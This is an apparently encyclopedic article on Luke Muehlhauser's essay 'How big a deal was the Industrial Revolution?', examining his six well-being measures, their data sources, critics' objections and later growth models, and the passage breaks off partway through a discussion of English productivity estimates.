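# Luke Muehlhauser's essay "How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?"

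## The essay, its question and its argument

*How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* is a long essay that Luke Muehlhauser published on his personal website in 2017. The Industrial Revolution was the shift to machine production and fossil energy that began in Britain, roughly between 1760 and 1830. Muehlhauser wanted to know how much human life differed before and after it. He charted six measures of well-being from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE and found that they stayed nearly flat until about 1800, then rose steeply. He tentatively concluded that nothing else in recorded history changed these measures by a remotely similar amount.

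Muehlhauser came to the subject as an amateur. He had joined Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now named Coefficient Giving, in 2015, after running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. His research at Open Philanthropy covered the social sciences, global catastrophic risks, animal consciousness and forecasting, according to his Coefficient Giving staff profile, *Luke Muehlhauser*. He is now Managing Director, AI Governance & International Policy, a recent title. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving announced in *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* that Watney was taking over its work on US AI policy, and that Muehlhauser had renamed his team to make the division clear.

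The essay began as one of Muehlhauser's investigations for Open Philanthropy. By his own account, he became fascinated and spent personal time expanding parts of it, until vetting and editing it for the organization's website would have taken more work than it was worth. He posted it as a personal project instead, with an opening note warning that it does not represent Open Philanthropy's position on anything and should be read as his own guesses and opinions. Many of the numbers are rough estimates that never went through the organization's usual checks.

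### The question behind it

A funder who wants to do as much good as possible can ask which developments might have an extremely large effect on civilization, and whether anyone can nudge them in a good direction. Muehlhauser's example of a past success is the Green Revolution, the twentieth-century spread of improved farming methods in poor countries. The Rockefeller Foundation funded work that led to it, and some people credit the Green Revolution with turning India from a country in famine into a wheat exporter and with saving over a billion people from starvation. Muehlhauser takes these claims from remarks by Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's managing director, and adds that the real causal effect is hard to discern. The foundation could not have known in advance how much its funding would achieve, but one success of that size can make up for many failures. Karnofsky calls funding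 based on this idea "hits-based giving."

Some future developments might matter even more than the Green Revolution did. Muehlhauser uses "transformative" for a change about as large as the one that followed the Industrial Revolution, for better or worse. He took this usage from Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, and he admits that it is awkward because most people use the word for much smaller things. Identifying transformative developments requires some idea of how large that change was, so he set out to estimate how different life was before and after the Industrial Revolution, whether any other transition in recorded history compares, and how bad a catastrophe would have to be to do damage on a similar scale. For simplicity he considered only human welfare, though he said he would like to look at non-human welfare as well.

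### Periods and method

Muehlhauser's "pre-industrial" period runs from 1000 BCE to 1760, and his "post-industrial" period runs from 1800 to 2000, an end date chosen to make several data sources easier to line up. By "post-industrial" he means after industrialization got going, not an economy of offices and services. The later period starts three decades before the conventional end of the Revolution because the curves start to turn at about that point. He places the turn in many global measures somewhere between 1800 and 1880.

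He calls such a turn a trajectory change, by which he means a lasting bend in the long-run course of a measure, not a temporary rise or fall. A plague that cuts life expectancy for only a decade does not count. Picking the boundary after looking at the curves does little harm here, though it would be a serious fault in a statistical test. Moving the boundary by a few decades would hardly alter a comparison between the highest points on either side.

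Muehlhauser lists what he takes to be the key aspects of human well-being, looks for a measure of each with estimates going back to about 1000 BCE, charts the measures, and examines how much they differ before and after the Industrial Revolution. The search for data affected the outcome most. He found no usable long-run data for subjective well-being (feeling good, being satisfied with one's life, having a sense of purpose) or social well-being (trust, community, relationships), so he dropped both from his list.

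That left physical health, economic well-being and three kinds of "empowerment" to live the life one wants. Muehlhauser uses six measures for these: life expectancy at birth, GDP per capita, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy capture (all the energy people take from their environment as food, fuel and raw materials), war-making capacity (a relative score for the destructive power of armed forces, used as a proxy for technology) and the share of people living in a democracy. For the final comparison, he looks at the charts and does a little arithmetic, without a statistical model. For example, he compares a pre-industrial variation in life expectancy of perhaps 5 years with a later gain of about 36.

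### The argument, premise by premise

Muehlhauser does not lay his case out formally, but it comes apart into these steps:

1. The six measures track human well-being, at least roughly.
2. Before about 1800 they barely moved, compared with what came later.
3. Soon after 1800 they all rose sharply, and they rose together.
4. No other transition in recorded history, good or bad, was of similar size.
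5. So future developments may also differ in importance by orders of magnitude, and people choosing among them should not forget it.

Whether the measures track well-being is partly a value judgment. Muehlhauser says his list isn't philosophically precise and expects readers to dispute it. The list omits some aspects of well-being, which is a problem for readers who think happiness is most of what matters, because income, health and the other measures give only indirect evidence about it.

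Both theory and data support the claim that income changed little before 1800. In a Malthusian equilibrium, population growth absorbs gains in output, so average income stays near subsistence. The journalist Matthew Yglesias explains the mechanism in Slow Boring's *Human history in the very long run* (2021). People who settle new farmland start out comfortably, with orchards, some pasture and a little grain. More of their children survive. The larger population needs more calories from each acre, so grain replaces the orchards and then some of the pasture, and everyone ends up working harder for worse food. The gains from a new invention disappear in the same way if progress is slow enough for population to catch up.

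The process also works in reverse, with a fall in population raising incomes. Muehlhauser quotes the historian Jongman, who called the Black Death "a blessing in disguise for the survivors" because fewer people now shared the land. Jongman also estimates that pre-industrial incomes ranged from near subsistence to about three times that, and that Rome in the late Republic and early Empire was a rare case of real growth, with population and income per head rising together. These variations are compatible with the argument, which requires earlier swings to be small compared with the later rise, and a threefold range is small compared with what the richest countries have seen since. The Malthusian account does not explain every measure, however. For example, it offers no obvious reason why democracy should have been rare.

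The six measures rose together, which is less trivial than it looks on the chart. Muehlhauser points out that they could easily have diverged, with large swings up and down over the millennia. But he concedes that they are not independent, since technology makes higher energy use possible and energy capture is closely related to GDP. Their shared rise is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the measures were independent.

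The argument is loosest where it moves from history to the future. One enormous change in three thousand years shows that changes can differ that much in size, but it doesn't help predict which ones will be large. Muehlhauser gives the example of a universal cure for cancer, which would add an estimated 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States and less elsewhere. He expects vastly larger effects from AI systems able to automate most human labor, or from preventing a large nuclear war, though he says he has no precise estimates for either. Size alone would not settle where a funder's money should go, since an important problem may be intractable or already have plenty of funders. The main text ends with Muehlhauser writing, "I'd like to check".

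### Did industrialization cause the change?

The first four premises do not require that industrialization caused the rise. Muehlhauser nevertheless assumes, "for convenience", what he takes to be the common view, that the Industrial Revolution was the primary cause of the trajectory changes. He calls this view "quite plausibly wrong, and certainly hard to prove", and asks in passing which events the name refers to. In a note, he says he finds it plausible that the Revolution was the primary cause of most or all of the changes, but is not sure whether he should think it probable.

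Muehlhauser relies mostly on the opinions of economic historians for support. McCloskey ranks the Industrial Revolution as the most important event since the domestication of plants and animals, perhaps since the invention of language. Clark points out that efficiency growth in successful economies rose from close to zero to close to 1 percent a year, and that real incomes in the most fortunate countries rose ten- to fifteen-fold over two centuries. For Lucas, the novelty was that production began to grow much faster than population; in other words, the Malthusian equilibrium broke. These judgments concern the economy, and Muehlhauser notes that such writers do not necessarily address his particular measures. One could accept everything they say and still doubt that factories brought democracy.

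Most of the trajectory changes came several decades after 1830, a delay that needs explaining if industrialization was the cause. (Muehlhauser is not quite consistent about this, since his main text puts many of them toward the end of the Revolution or shortly afterwards.) He suggests two partial explanations. Industry took a while to spread beyond Britain and Western Europe, so worldwide averages would respond late. And within each region, including Britain, industrialization usually took a few decades or more to improve the lives of the population at large. Yglesias mentions a British example of this second lag. On Robert Allen's account, working-class wages did not start rising until around 1840.

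If those explanations are right, places that industrialized first should have improved first. Muehlhauser suggested this test in a 2018 interview with the news site Vox, for an article that the blog Poor Man Survival later reposted as *Human history, in one chart* (2019). He said that a chart alone does not demonstrate causation, and that one would have to compare when each region industrialized with when its well-being changed. His essay has a little of that evidence. Income per person turned upward sooner in the countries that industrialized earlier, and life expectancy rose in Europe well before it did in China or India. This fits the causal view but does not prove it, because the early industrializers also differed from other countries in their science, politics and trade, any of which might have driven both industry and health.

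Another doubt is whether the Industrial Revolution is the right unit of analysis. Jason Crawford (2022) argues that too much discussion of it focuses on a few highlights, such as steam and coal, when it was part of broader and longer trends. If he is right, the bend in the curves would be just as large, but its cause may be something that also produced the Industrial Revolution.

Economic historians also disagree about how gradual or discontinuous the changes were. Muehlhauser cites Mokyr, Berg and Hudson, Broadberry, Goldstone and van Neuss, and does not try to settle the dispute. It matters more for explaining the changes than for measuring their size, since showing that a cause came before its effects is hard when historians disagree about when the changes began. Muehlhauser says his aim is to assess the magnitude, and he leaves the study of causes to others.

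### The companion post and the essay's readers

Muehlhauser's shorter companion blog post is much less guarded. Granting the causal assumption, he summed up recorded history in one sentence: "Everything was awful for a very long time, and then the industrial revolution happened." He offered three speculations. The first restates the essay's finding that life was pretty awful by modern standards until the Industrial Revolution, and that most things people care about got vastly better within a century or two. The second is that an analysis of all the data, if it were possible, would show that productivity explains most of the historical variation in well-being, with political freedom as a secondary factor. The third is that it would take a great many deaths, maybe 15 percent of world population or more, to knock civilization off its present course. He warned that these ideas, especially the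 last two, were unstable, and that a little more study and debate could lead him to revise them heavily or abandon them.

The Vox article brought the chart to a general readership in November 2018. Its writer repeated Muehlhauser's cautions about causation and about the many measures that lack long-run data, but went further than he had by saying that each measure was "completely flat" over almost all of human history. Muehlhauser had included a close-up of income before 1800 in which it fluctuates a fair bit.

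On Twitter, CarwilBJ asked why Vox had not consulted a single historian or anthropologist. CarwilBJ also complained that several of the data sets project conditions around 1800 back to the beginning of time, so it is unsurprising that they show no earlier change. In the same thread, CarwilBJ dismissed war-making capacity and energy capture as "essentially the Industrial Revolution's metrics for itself". The complaint about projection has some merit. Muehlhauser acknowledged that he based parts of the early curves on historians' general impressions, so the smoothness of those parts is not evidence that conditions were stable. The complaint is a weaker objection to the claim about the later rise, unless pre-industrial life was far better than those historians believe.

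Others accepted the chart but debated what lesson to draw from it. A commentary that accompanied an extract from the Vox article, *When you see human history, in a single graph*, emphasized the tensions between the trends: less poverty and more democracy, but also growth in energy use and output that threatens the climate, and longer lives but a greater capacity for war.

Yglesias used the chart in Slow Boring in December 2021 and became more worried about downside risks. Sustained improvement covers only a small part of recorded history, which is itself a small part of the human past, so he distrusts categorical statements based on 150 years of observation. He had once dismissed the fear that automation could lead to bad economic outcomes because people had always had this fear and had always been wrong. He came to think they had not always been wrong, because in his view the adoption of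 agriculture lowered average living standards for thousands of years. He thought it unlikely, but not impossible, that another such event was about to happen.

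## The six measures and the data behind them

Nobody in 1000 BCE collected statistics on any of the six measures, so the older part of each curve in Muehlhauser's chart is inferred, assumed or simply drawn. For several curves, better data begin close to 1800, which is also about where the curves bend. This makes the bends harder to trust, more so for some measures than for others.

### Life expectancy

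Muehlhauser uses life expectancy at birth as his measure of physical health because it reflects most of what can harm the body, from malnutrition and infection to accidents and war. He considered adult height, which researchers can infer from old bones, but could not make a worldwide estimate he trusted.

Muehlhauser drew the pre-industrial part of the life expectancy curve as a line rising slowly from 25 to 30 years, to match what he took to be the general view of historians. By 2000 the world average was about 36 years above the top of that line. The evidence behind the line is patchy. Skeletons from Neolithic Egypt suggest 21 years, one estimate for London in the mid-1700s is 25, and Chinese family lineages give 26 for 1644–1739 and 32 for the century after. Coale's range of 20 to 35 years for Europe before the late eighteenth century comes from working out what death rates must have been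 for population to stay fairly stable, rather than from remains or records of deaths. Another figure, 22 years for Benedictine monks in Canterbury, presumably counts the years left after some later age rather than from birth, since people become monks later in life.

None of this changes the main result. The highest pre-industrial estimate Muehlhauser found, for late imperial China, is in the upper thirties to lower forties. Even if the whole world had averaged 40, the gain by 2000 would be about 26 years. Muehlhauser says true data would be less smooth than the line, with sharp dips at catastrophes such as the Black Death, though he believes life expectancy soon recovered each time.

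### GDP per capita

Muehlhauser uses GDP per capita to measure economic well-being because it is the most widely available income measure across time and place, and because higher output also pays for things like health care and schooling. His figures come from De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998) and are in 1990 international dollars, a unit meant to buy the same amount in every country. World GDP per capita stayed between about $90 and $200 up to 1800, then reached $300 in 1850, $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000.

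De Long, an economist at Berkeley, had a ready-made series for world income per person only from 1820, compiled by the economic historian Angus Maddison. From the early nineteenth century to the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual world population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. De Long assumed that the same relationship held earlier and used it to calculate income from the growth rates in existing population estimates. His figure for the year 1 is therefore a guess about population growth converted into dollars, rather than a direct estimate of what people produced that year.

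This weakens the essay's second premise a little. De Long's method assumes the Malthusian link, so the Malthusian theory and the income data are not fully independent reasons to think that incomes stayed low before 1800. In a 2014 reprint, Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present [1998]* (2014), De Long described the income estimates as "largely-Malthusian" and said that his thinking on a number of issues had changed since 1998.

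The population figures also have problems. Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History*, written by an ancient historian, points out that serious estimates differ by a factor of three for the Roman Empire under Augustus and by a factor of twenty for the Americas in 1492. Compilers of world totals tend to assume exponential growth and choose numbers to fit, so the smooth growth in their tables is not evidence that population grew smoothly. De Long wrote that agreement among such tables does not mean that the estimates are correct, "just that they are the same."

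CarwilBJ objected that money is a poor way to compare cultures or periods, and Book and Sword adds that people in the ancient world exchanged only a tiny fraction of goods and services for money. De Long's figures don't require anyone to have used money, because the unit is supposed to value whatever people produced at modern prices. But the objection still matters, because no price list covers both the ancient and modern worlds. Book and Sword compares a forager in 10,000 BCE, who owned a few things made nearby, with a resident of Augustan Italy, who lived in a brick building and owned boxes of goods made by specialists, some with materials from hundreds of miles away. De Long's world averages for those two dates are 93 and 109.

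The size of the later rise depends heavily on whether the estimates are adjusted for new kinds of goods. Standard methods value past output at recent prices and ignore that many goods did not exist then. De Long thought this was a serious omission, and said he would be extremely unhappy if he kept his income but could buy only things made before 1800. He estimated that about three quarters of world spending now goes to kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, so he "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied growth since then by four. The table compares this preferred series with the one he published for readers who reject the adjustment, both in 1990 international dollars per person.

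| Year | With new-goods adjustment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 BCE | 127 | 471 |
| 1 CE | 109 | 404 |
| 1300 | 89 | 331 |
| 1800 | 195 | 722 |
| 1850 | 300 | 788 |
| 1900 | 679 | 1,263 |
| 2000 | 6,539 | 6,103 |

Income rose about 34-fold between 1800 and 2000 with the adjustment and about 8.5-fold without it. The adjustment also changes the timing, because it adds growth only after 1800. Between 1800 and 1850, income grew 54 percent in the adjusted series but only 9 percent in the unadjusted one. Muehlhauser charts the adjusted figures and does not discuss the difference. Even an 8.5-fold rise is far larger than anything earlier in the record, but much of the sharp bend just after 1800 comes from De Long's decision to adjust the figures.

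*How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background document for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, names De Long's series and the Maddison Project as the only attempts to estimate long-run world growth that come close to best practice. By De Long's account, Maddison also assumed that income per person was nearly flat between 1500 and 1820, with no change in Asia and Africa and growth of 0.1 or 0.2 percent a year elsewhere.

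Researchers have since added much more country data. The latest version of the Maddison Project database runs to 2022 and includes annual estimates before 1820 where they exist. In the notes to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2025), its compilers warn that no official statistics fully cover the period before 1900. The estimates also depend on the choice of price benchmark, and *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2025) compares the biases of three benchmarks.

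The country figures fluctuate more than De Long's world average. *Capitalism and extreme poverty* (Sullivan and Hickel 2023) cites an earlier version of the database in which income per person fell by 43 percent in China and 32 percent in Mexico between 1700 and 1820. De Long estimates that average world income rose by 19 percent between 1700 and 1800, because he treats that century's rapid population growth as a sign of prosperity. If the newer figures for China are about right, part of the later rise in income there was a recovery from an earlier fall.

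### Extreme poverty

Muehlhauser also charts the share of people in extreme poverty, because an average doesn't show that an extra $500 does far more for someone living on $2 a day than for someone on $50,000 a year. In his data, extreme poverty means living on less than $1 a day, adjusted for the cost of living. He suspects that the trend would look much the same with a line of $5 or even $20 a day.

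The poverty data start in 1820 and combine World Bank figures for recent decades with estimates by Bourguignon and Morrisson, who put 84 percent of the world in extreme poverty in 1820. For earlier centuries Muehlhauser drew another gently sloping line, relying on a statement by Max Roser and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina that only a small elite had ever lived better. CarwilBJ complained, correctly, that the cited source does not go back before 1820.

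Later work has changed the estimates after 1820 and made the line before 1820 look doubtful. In *Global extreme poverty*, Moatsos replaced the single dollar threshold with a separate one for each country and year. He calculated the cheapest way to buy a minimum of calories, protein and fat at local prices, scaled the cost up to a somewhat better diet, and added an allowance for housing, clothing and heating. By this method, 76 percent of the world was extremely poor in 1820 and 10 percent in 2018. Our World in Data's *The short history of global living conditions* (2016) now uses his series and explains that the series counts food families grew themselves. This partly answers CarwilBJ's complaint that such measures start with money and ignore living conditions.

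The early estimates are still weak. The price survey Moatsos relies on began in 1924. He extends his poverty lines to earlier years with general price indices, but before 1884 they cover only 23 percent of the world's population. He gives the 1820 and 1870 estimates for every region the lowest of four quality grades.

Sullivan and Hickel reject the view that nearly everyone was destitute before industry. Their main objection is that Moatsos, like Bourguignon and Morrisson, uses growth in national income to work out what poor people had in the past. If a landowner encloses a forest for timber, GDP goes up, but the villagers who used the forest lose something that the national accounts never counted. Sullivan and Hickel instead ask whether a labourer's wages for 250 days' work, or 12 months in some Indian data, would buy basic food, cloth and fuel for a family of four. They find that unskilled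 urban workers in all five regions studied could usually afford this, except in times of famine, war or dispossession.

They also cite the economic historian Robert Allen, whose basic-needs approach Moatsos adapted but whose poverty estimates are much lower. Moatsos estimates that 80 percent of people in the United Kingdom lived in extreme poverty in 1820. Allen puts the figure for England at 5 to 10 percent in 1688 and finds that extreme poverty had disappeared there by the nineteenth century. For India, Moatsos estimates 65 percent in 1820 and Allen 23 percent in 1810. Since the two researchers define poverty in similar ways, most of the gap probably comes from how they estimate incomes.

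Neither side has good enough data to settle the matter, and the early part of this curve is the least trustworthy of the six. Urban labourers were a minority almost everywhere, and nobody knows how many of them found 250 days of work. Sullivan and Hickel warn that Allen's Indian figure comes from one region, Bihar, and may not represent the country. But their version would change the shape of Muehlhauser's line as well as its height. Extreme poverty in India might have been 5 to 10 percent around 1600, over 50 percent in the 1980s and, by Moatsos's figures, 9 percent in 2018. For India, the industrial era would then have brought a long deterioration before any improvement.

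### Energy capture

For energy capture, Muehlhauser used the historian Ian Morris's estimates of how many kilocalories people took from their environment per person per day, from 10,000 BCE to 2000 CE. The totals include animal feed as well as human food. They rise very slowly until just after 1800 and then rise sharply.

Morris made these estimates for the Western and Eastern cores, meaning the most developed region of each civilization at a given date, not for the whole world. The cores' locations change over time. The Western core was the Persian Empire in 400 BCE and Egypt, Syria and Iraq in 700 CE. Muehlhauser found no global series and guesses that one would show a somewhat gentler rise, since people outside the cores presumably used less energy.

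Muehlhauser included energy because people need it to do almost anything they want to do, and more of it makes most goals easier, as when power tools let you build a house faster. CarwilBJ thought this judged industry by its own standard, and added that mid-century anthropologists who treated energy per person as a measure of progress later changed their minds. According to CarwilBJ, research on the adoption of agriculture found that people captured more energy but had shorter lives and less freedom and leisure.

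That example predates the period the essay covers, but it shows that energy and well-being can move in opposite directions. The charge of circularity is also partly right. If the Industrial Revolution was a shift to machines and fossil fuel, a jump in energy use is almost part of the definition and therefore unsurprising. Energy use is some evidence of what people were able to do, but much weaker evidence of whether their lives went better. The charge does not apply to life expectancy, which could easily have stayed the same while factories multiplied.

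### War-making capacity

Muehlhauser wanted a measure of technology that covered thousands of years. Data on patents and research spending are too recent, Peregrine's *Atlas of Cultural Evolution* stops at 1500 CE, and another dataset covers only three dates, the last of them also 1500. He settled on Morris's score for war-making capacity, which he admits might seem an odd measure of well-being. He reasons that a society that can fly bombs across the world in hours can also fly passengers and goods, and one that can mass-produce chemical weapons can probably make fertilizer and penicillin. War is also unusually well documented, because historians, armies and artists have been so keen to record it.

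Morris starts from the number of fighters a society can field, then adjusts for the range and force of their weapons and for their speed, defences and supplies. He adds judgements about less well-documented factors such as morale and leadership, and borrows ideas from war gamers, who have long tried to put numbers on such comparisons. He gives the West in 2000 the maximum of 250 points and scores everyone else relative to that.

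Because a nuclear power sets the top of the scale, all pre-industrial scores are near zero. The American Eighth Air Force dropped the equivalent of 700,000 tons of TNT on Germany in three years of the Second World War. In 1961 the Soviet Union tested a single bomb with a yield of at least 50 million tons. No army before 1600 scores as high as 0.2 points, which is less than a thousandth of the modern score, and very few before 1500 reach 0.1. If an ancient state doubled its military power from 0.1 to 0.2 points, the line on the chart would rise by 0.04 percent of the chart's height.

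Morris acknowledges that his scores for 1900 and earlier could be far off in percentage terms, though the errors are tiny in points. Muehlhauser says that the chart shows little beyond the large gap between industrial and pre-industrial armies. The flat early line is therefore not evidence that military technology stood still. Cavalry, for example, may have mattered a great deal to the people it attacked.

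The essay's score for war has no physical unit, so CarwilBJ was wrong to claim that it measures war in "some kind of energy unit" instead of deaths. Tons of TNT appear only in Morris's explanation of why modern weapons score so high. But the score does leave out deaths, and a larger nuclear arsenal counts as an improvement. The measure can stand for well-being only if peaceful technology advances along with weapons, and even then it omits the danger that the weapons create.

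### Democracy

Muehlhauser measures political freedom by the share of people living in a democracy, reasoning that democracies tend to respond better to what citizens want and to protect their rights. He classifies governments using Polity IV, a dataset that rates regimes from 1800 onward. By its standards, 0.69 percent of people lived in a democracy in 1800. He entered zero for every earlier year, which he calls "somewhat inaccurate", but he is confident that proper ratings would have kept the share close to zero until near the end of the Industrial Revolution.

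CarwilBJ objected that this treats all non-state societies as undemocratic, and offered the Iroquois as a counterexample. This is a fair criticism of the label, because the curve tracks the spread of only one kind of elected national government. Counting societies like the Iroquois would raise the early part of the curve above zero, but how far depends on what share of humanity lived in them and how democratic they were, and Muehlhauser estimated neither. Even for elected national governments, the curve overstates how democratic the nineteenth century was, because many people in countries that counted as democracies could not vote. Muehlhauser suspects that a curve for the share of people with political rights would rise later and more gradually.

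This is also the measure that has changed most since 2000, when his chart ends. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) found in *Democracy Report 2026* that 26 percent of the world's people lived in democracies at the end of 2025, down from 50 percent in 2005. Only 7 percent lived in what they call liberal democracies, where courts and legislatures also keep the executive in check. They work with V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg that collects ratings from thousands of experts.

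The size of the fall depends heavily on India. Our World in Data's *The world has recently become less democratic* (2022), updated in April 2026, uses a classification built on V-Dem's data that no longer counts India as a democracy, while another index, the Lexical Index, still does. Counting India's 1.4 billion people as living in a democracy would raise the 2025 share from 26 to roughly 44 percent. The essay's own source, Polity, can't be used to check this because its ratings stop in 2018. But every index that Our World in Data consulted shows Indian democracy weakening, and democracy has retreated before, in the 1930s and again in the 1960s and 1970s. Even 26 percent is far above the level of 1800, but gains on this measure are easier to lose than gains in life expectancy.

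### What Muehlhauser could not chart

Subjective and social well-being have no curve because researchers began measuring them only recently. Muehlhauser thinks it is hard to say whether happiness would have followed the other measures. People who now live in conditions like those before the Industrial Revolution report much lower well-being than most, which suggests it would have. But people adapt to their circumstances, and perhaps most people in the past had done so. Even if old survey data existed, they might not settle the question, since researchers have mostly not tested whether such questionnaires mean the same thing in different cultures and centuries.

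The gap is wide even for recent times. In *Has life gotten better?*, Karnofsky went through every chart on Our World in Data for evidence about the last couple of hundred years. He found strong improvement in health, hunger and education. The limited data on mental health looked mostly flat, and he found no good series on job satisfaction or a sense of meaning. He guesses that these improved too, at least in richer countries, partly because people have more choice of jobs and partners.

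Of the measures he left out, Muehlhauser tried hardest to include slavery. He thought the share of people not enslaved might be the best measure of political freedom, since slavery takes away so many freedoms at once. He planned to collect every scholarly estimate of the enslaved share of a population, match these with regional population figures, and fill each gap with the figure from the most similar time and place. Once he had covered about 40 percent of humanity at each date, he would make quicker guesses for the rest and show the result to specialists. He gathered many estimates in a spreadsheet but ran out of time, and he doubted that anyone could distinguish consistently between the many forms of bondage.

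As he read, Muehlhauser changed his mind several times about what the curve would look like. A chart of the dates when states abolished slavery resembles his other curves. Iceland was first in 1117, progress was slow until about 1775, and then abolitions came quickly. But a law may come long after a practice has faded. About a tenth of the English population was enslaved before the Norman Conquest of 1066, and slavery disappeared in England soon afterwards. In France, serfdom had almost entirely replaced slavery by 1200. This evidence suggested that the curve turned many centuries before the Industrial Revolution.

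After further reading, he moved back towards a later date. Northern Europe was the exception, and slavery flourished in the Islamic world during the same centuries. Many serfs were not much freer than slaves, so replacing slavery with serfdom may not have been a great gain. The worldwide movement against slavery began more or less with British campaigners between about 1800 and 1840, and Britain then pressed abolition on much of the world. But the historian Seymour Drescher writes that slavery within Africa was reaching its greatest extent in the 1850s and 1860s, just as the Americas closed to enslaved Africans, and that in many areas between a fifth and a half of the population was enslaved. On that evidence, freedom from slavery may have been falling in much of Africa while other measures were starting to climb.

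## How sharp the change after 1800 was, and whether anything else compares

Muehlhauser's summary chart uses linear scales, on which equal distances stand for equal amounts. Anything that grows by a steady percentage looks flat and then steep on such a scale. For example, a quantity that doubles every 500 years from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE ends up 64 times as large, and it gains half of its final size in the last 500 years. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal proportional changes, the same growth is a straight line.

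The choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale matters a lot for income. In the series Muehlhauser charts, GDP per capita varied about 2.2-fold up to 1800, then rose about 34-fold by 2000. Life expectancy was between 25 and 30 years until 1800, then rose 2.2-fold to about 66. Proportionally, that gain is no larger than the variation in income before 1800. The table divides each measure's rise after 1800 by its range before 1800, first in dollars or years and then in doublings, each of which takes up the same height on a logarithmic chart.

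| Measure | Later rise relative to earlier range, by amount | The same, by doublings |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per capita, with the new-goods adjustment | 60 times | 4.5 times |
| GDP per capita, without it | 14 times | 2.7 times |
| Life expectancy | 7 times | 4.3 times |

The later change is larger in every case, but "60 times" and "2.7 times" give very different impressions. For income, I think the proportional comparison is fairer, because extra money helps people less when they are already rich. For life expectancy, the difference in years seems more natural. The choice of scale matters most for the war-making scores, because a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 points looks as large on a logarithmic chart as a rise from 125 to 250.

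In *How Sharp a Turn Did Humans Take in the Industrial Revolution?* (2017), Freitas-Groff objected that if relative progress is what matters, the date of the "explosion" depends on the scale of the chart, and earlier eras may have mattered as much as the industrial one. Muehlhauser answered that a sharp jump remains around 1800–1870 on a logarithmic scale. Freitas-Groff largely accepted this, reporting that commenters had done the calculations and found growth sharper than exponential, but still worried that measurement errors probably get larger further back, so slow early growth could have gone undetected.

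That worry is reasonable, but income per person can't always have grown at anything like the modern rate, so its growth must have sped up at some point. If income without the new-goods adjustment had risen 8.5-fold in the two centuries before 1800, as it did in the two centuries after, the average person in 1600 would have lived on about 23 cents a day at 1990 prices, which is too little to survive on.

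The date of the change is less certain, because in the unadjusted series income growth sped up noticeably only after 1850. Income grew about 0.16 percent a year from its low point in 1300 to 1800, and about 0.17 percent a year from 1800 to 1850.

### A break or a long acceleration

Several people have asked whether the industrial era broke with the past or continued an existing acceleration. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) fitted a curve to gross world product since 10,000 BCE, with a growth rate that rises as the economy gets larger. On axes scaled to make this curve a straight line, the agricultural and industrial revolutions both appear as "gentle ripples."

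Roodman then tested whether the departures from his model could be random variation. He added random shocks to the model, fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated many possible continuations. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, each time adding the earlier dates to the data, and output was again above the 90th percentile. He took three high results in a row as strong evidence that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

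Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modeled history as three periods of steady growth (hunting, farming and industry), each more than a hundred times faster than the one before. In this model, industry is a new mode of growth, but it arrived gradually. In the version Hanson prefers, industry's contribution to the world economy doesn't overtake the older part until 2020.

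The early data are too poor to show whether growth accelerated over a long period or changed in a one-off transition. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, reviewed the available datasets and found very little support for a long accelerating trend. A one-off transition fits at least as well. Garfinkel traced one widely used set of population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in the comments that these data are poor, but replied that growth since 1500, where the data are better, looks like continuous acceleration and fits badly with a few separate steps.

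The essay's argument depends only on what these models agree on, that growth became much faster in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. The models also describe total output, which for most of history grew mainly because population did. Muehlhauser's measures are nearly all averages or shares, so they leave out growth that came from rising population.

### Technology improved long before average income did

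De Long, whose income series the essay relies on, objects to the idea that nothing happened before 1800. De Long, in *The False Calm Before Steam*, proposes a rough index of the world's technology:

technology = average income × √population

Because the index uses the square root of population, it doubles if population quadruples while average income stays the same. The reasoning is that land and other resources are limited, so keeping four times as many people at the same standard of living takes better methods. But those people also work and think, so the technology need not be four times as good. De Long does not insist on the square root. He wanted an exponent on population between zero, which would give average income, and one, which would give total world product.

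He calls the results guesses. The doubling times in the table follow from his growth rates.

| Period | Growth of the index per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 800–1500 | 0.056% | about 1,240 years |
| 1500–1770 | 0.17% | about 410 years |
| 1770–1870 | 0.33% | about 210 years |
| Since 1870 | at least 2.1% | about 33 years |

The index rose almost fivefold between 1000 BCE and 1770, mostly because of population growth. De Long's textbook chapter *The Reality of Economic Growth* puts world population at 50 million in 1000 BCE and 900 million in 1800. That 18-fold rise would multiply the index by 4.2 even if income had not changed.

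The claim that little changed before 1800 is therefore true of average income but not of technology. People learned to do much more, and the gains went into supporting a larger population. Whether that improved human welfare depends on one's values. Someone who thinks it good in itself that more people get to live would see large gains before 1800 that aren't visible in averages. De Long also says he has no good way to value luxuries, culture or the technologies of domination, and he accepts that smaller improvements in technology once had larger effects on how societies worked.

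On his index, the largest change also comes after the Industrial Revolution. The growth rate roughly triples around 1500, doubles around 1770 and then rises about sixfold in 1870, four decades after the Industrial Revolution's conventional end. (De Long's prose gives 0.45 percent a year for the period before 1870, but the levels he lists imply about 0.34 percent, close to the figure in the table.) In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Brad DeLong on Intellectual and Technical Progress (Ep. 172)*, he put growth in 1870–1913 at about 1.7 percent a year, four times the rate of the previous century, which would still be the largest of the three jumps.

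### When growth began in England

Much better data exist for England, and they point to an earlier start. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870, using the wages of unskilled building workers and the size of the population. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the paper in 2025. In its simplest form, the model is

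log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log population

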